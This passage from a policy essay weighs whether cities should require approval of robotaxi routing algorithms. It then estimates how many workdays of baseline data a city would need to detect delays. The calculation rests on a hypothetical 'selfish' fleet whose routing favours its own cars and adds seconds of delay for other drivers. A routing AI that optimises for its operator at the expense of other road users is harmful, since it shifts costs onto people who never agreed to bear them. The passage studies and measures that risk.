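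The strongest objection to requiring approval of routing algorithms is that it is too early. Robotaxis make up 2 per cent of traffic or less, and no operator is known to route its cars with MARL. The simulators a city would use for an assessment also lack a good model of human drivers, so a company could fail because of the simulator's mistakes. Requiring approval now would therefore cost a lot and prevent little harm. Many cities couldn't impose it anyway. In California, state agencies issue the permits, and *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes a city looking for help elsewhere.

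A city needs to collect data before the fleets grow, because it can't go back and measure earlier travel times. Suppose the average travel time on a road varies by about a minute from one workday to the next. A common rule of thumb for a reliable before-and-after comparison is that each period needs 16 × (day-to-day variation / effect)² days. To detect the 14-second delay caused by a 10 per cent selfish fleet, the city would need about 290 workdays, or a little over a year, both before and after the change. To detect the 3-second delay at today's share, it would need about 25 years in each period.
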